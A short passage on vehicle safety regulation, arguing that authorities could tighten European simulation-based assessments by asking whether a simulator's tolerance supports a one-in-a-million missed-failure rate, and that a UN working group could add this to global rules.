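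An authority could make the European assessment stricter without changing its wording. Manufacturers already have to justify their tolerance as suitable for the test's purpose. If that purpose is to show a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, the missed-failure inequality means that the simulator must miss a real failure less than once in a million uses. The authority could then ask whether that figure rests on real trials, known physics, or an assumption about failures nobody has seen. The UN working group could add such a question to the global rules, which GlobalAutoRegs reports it expects to amend at least twice in its next phase of work.
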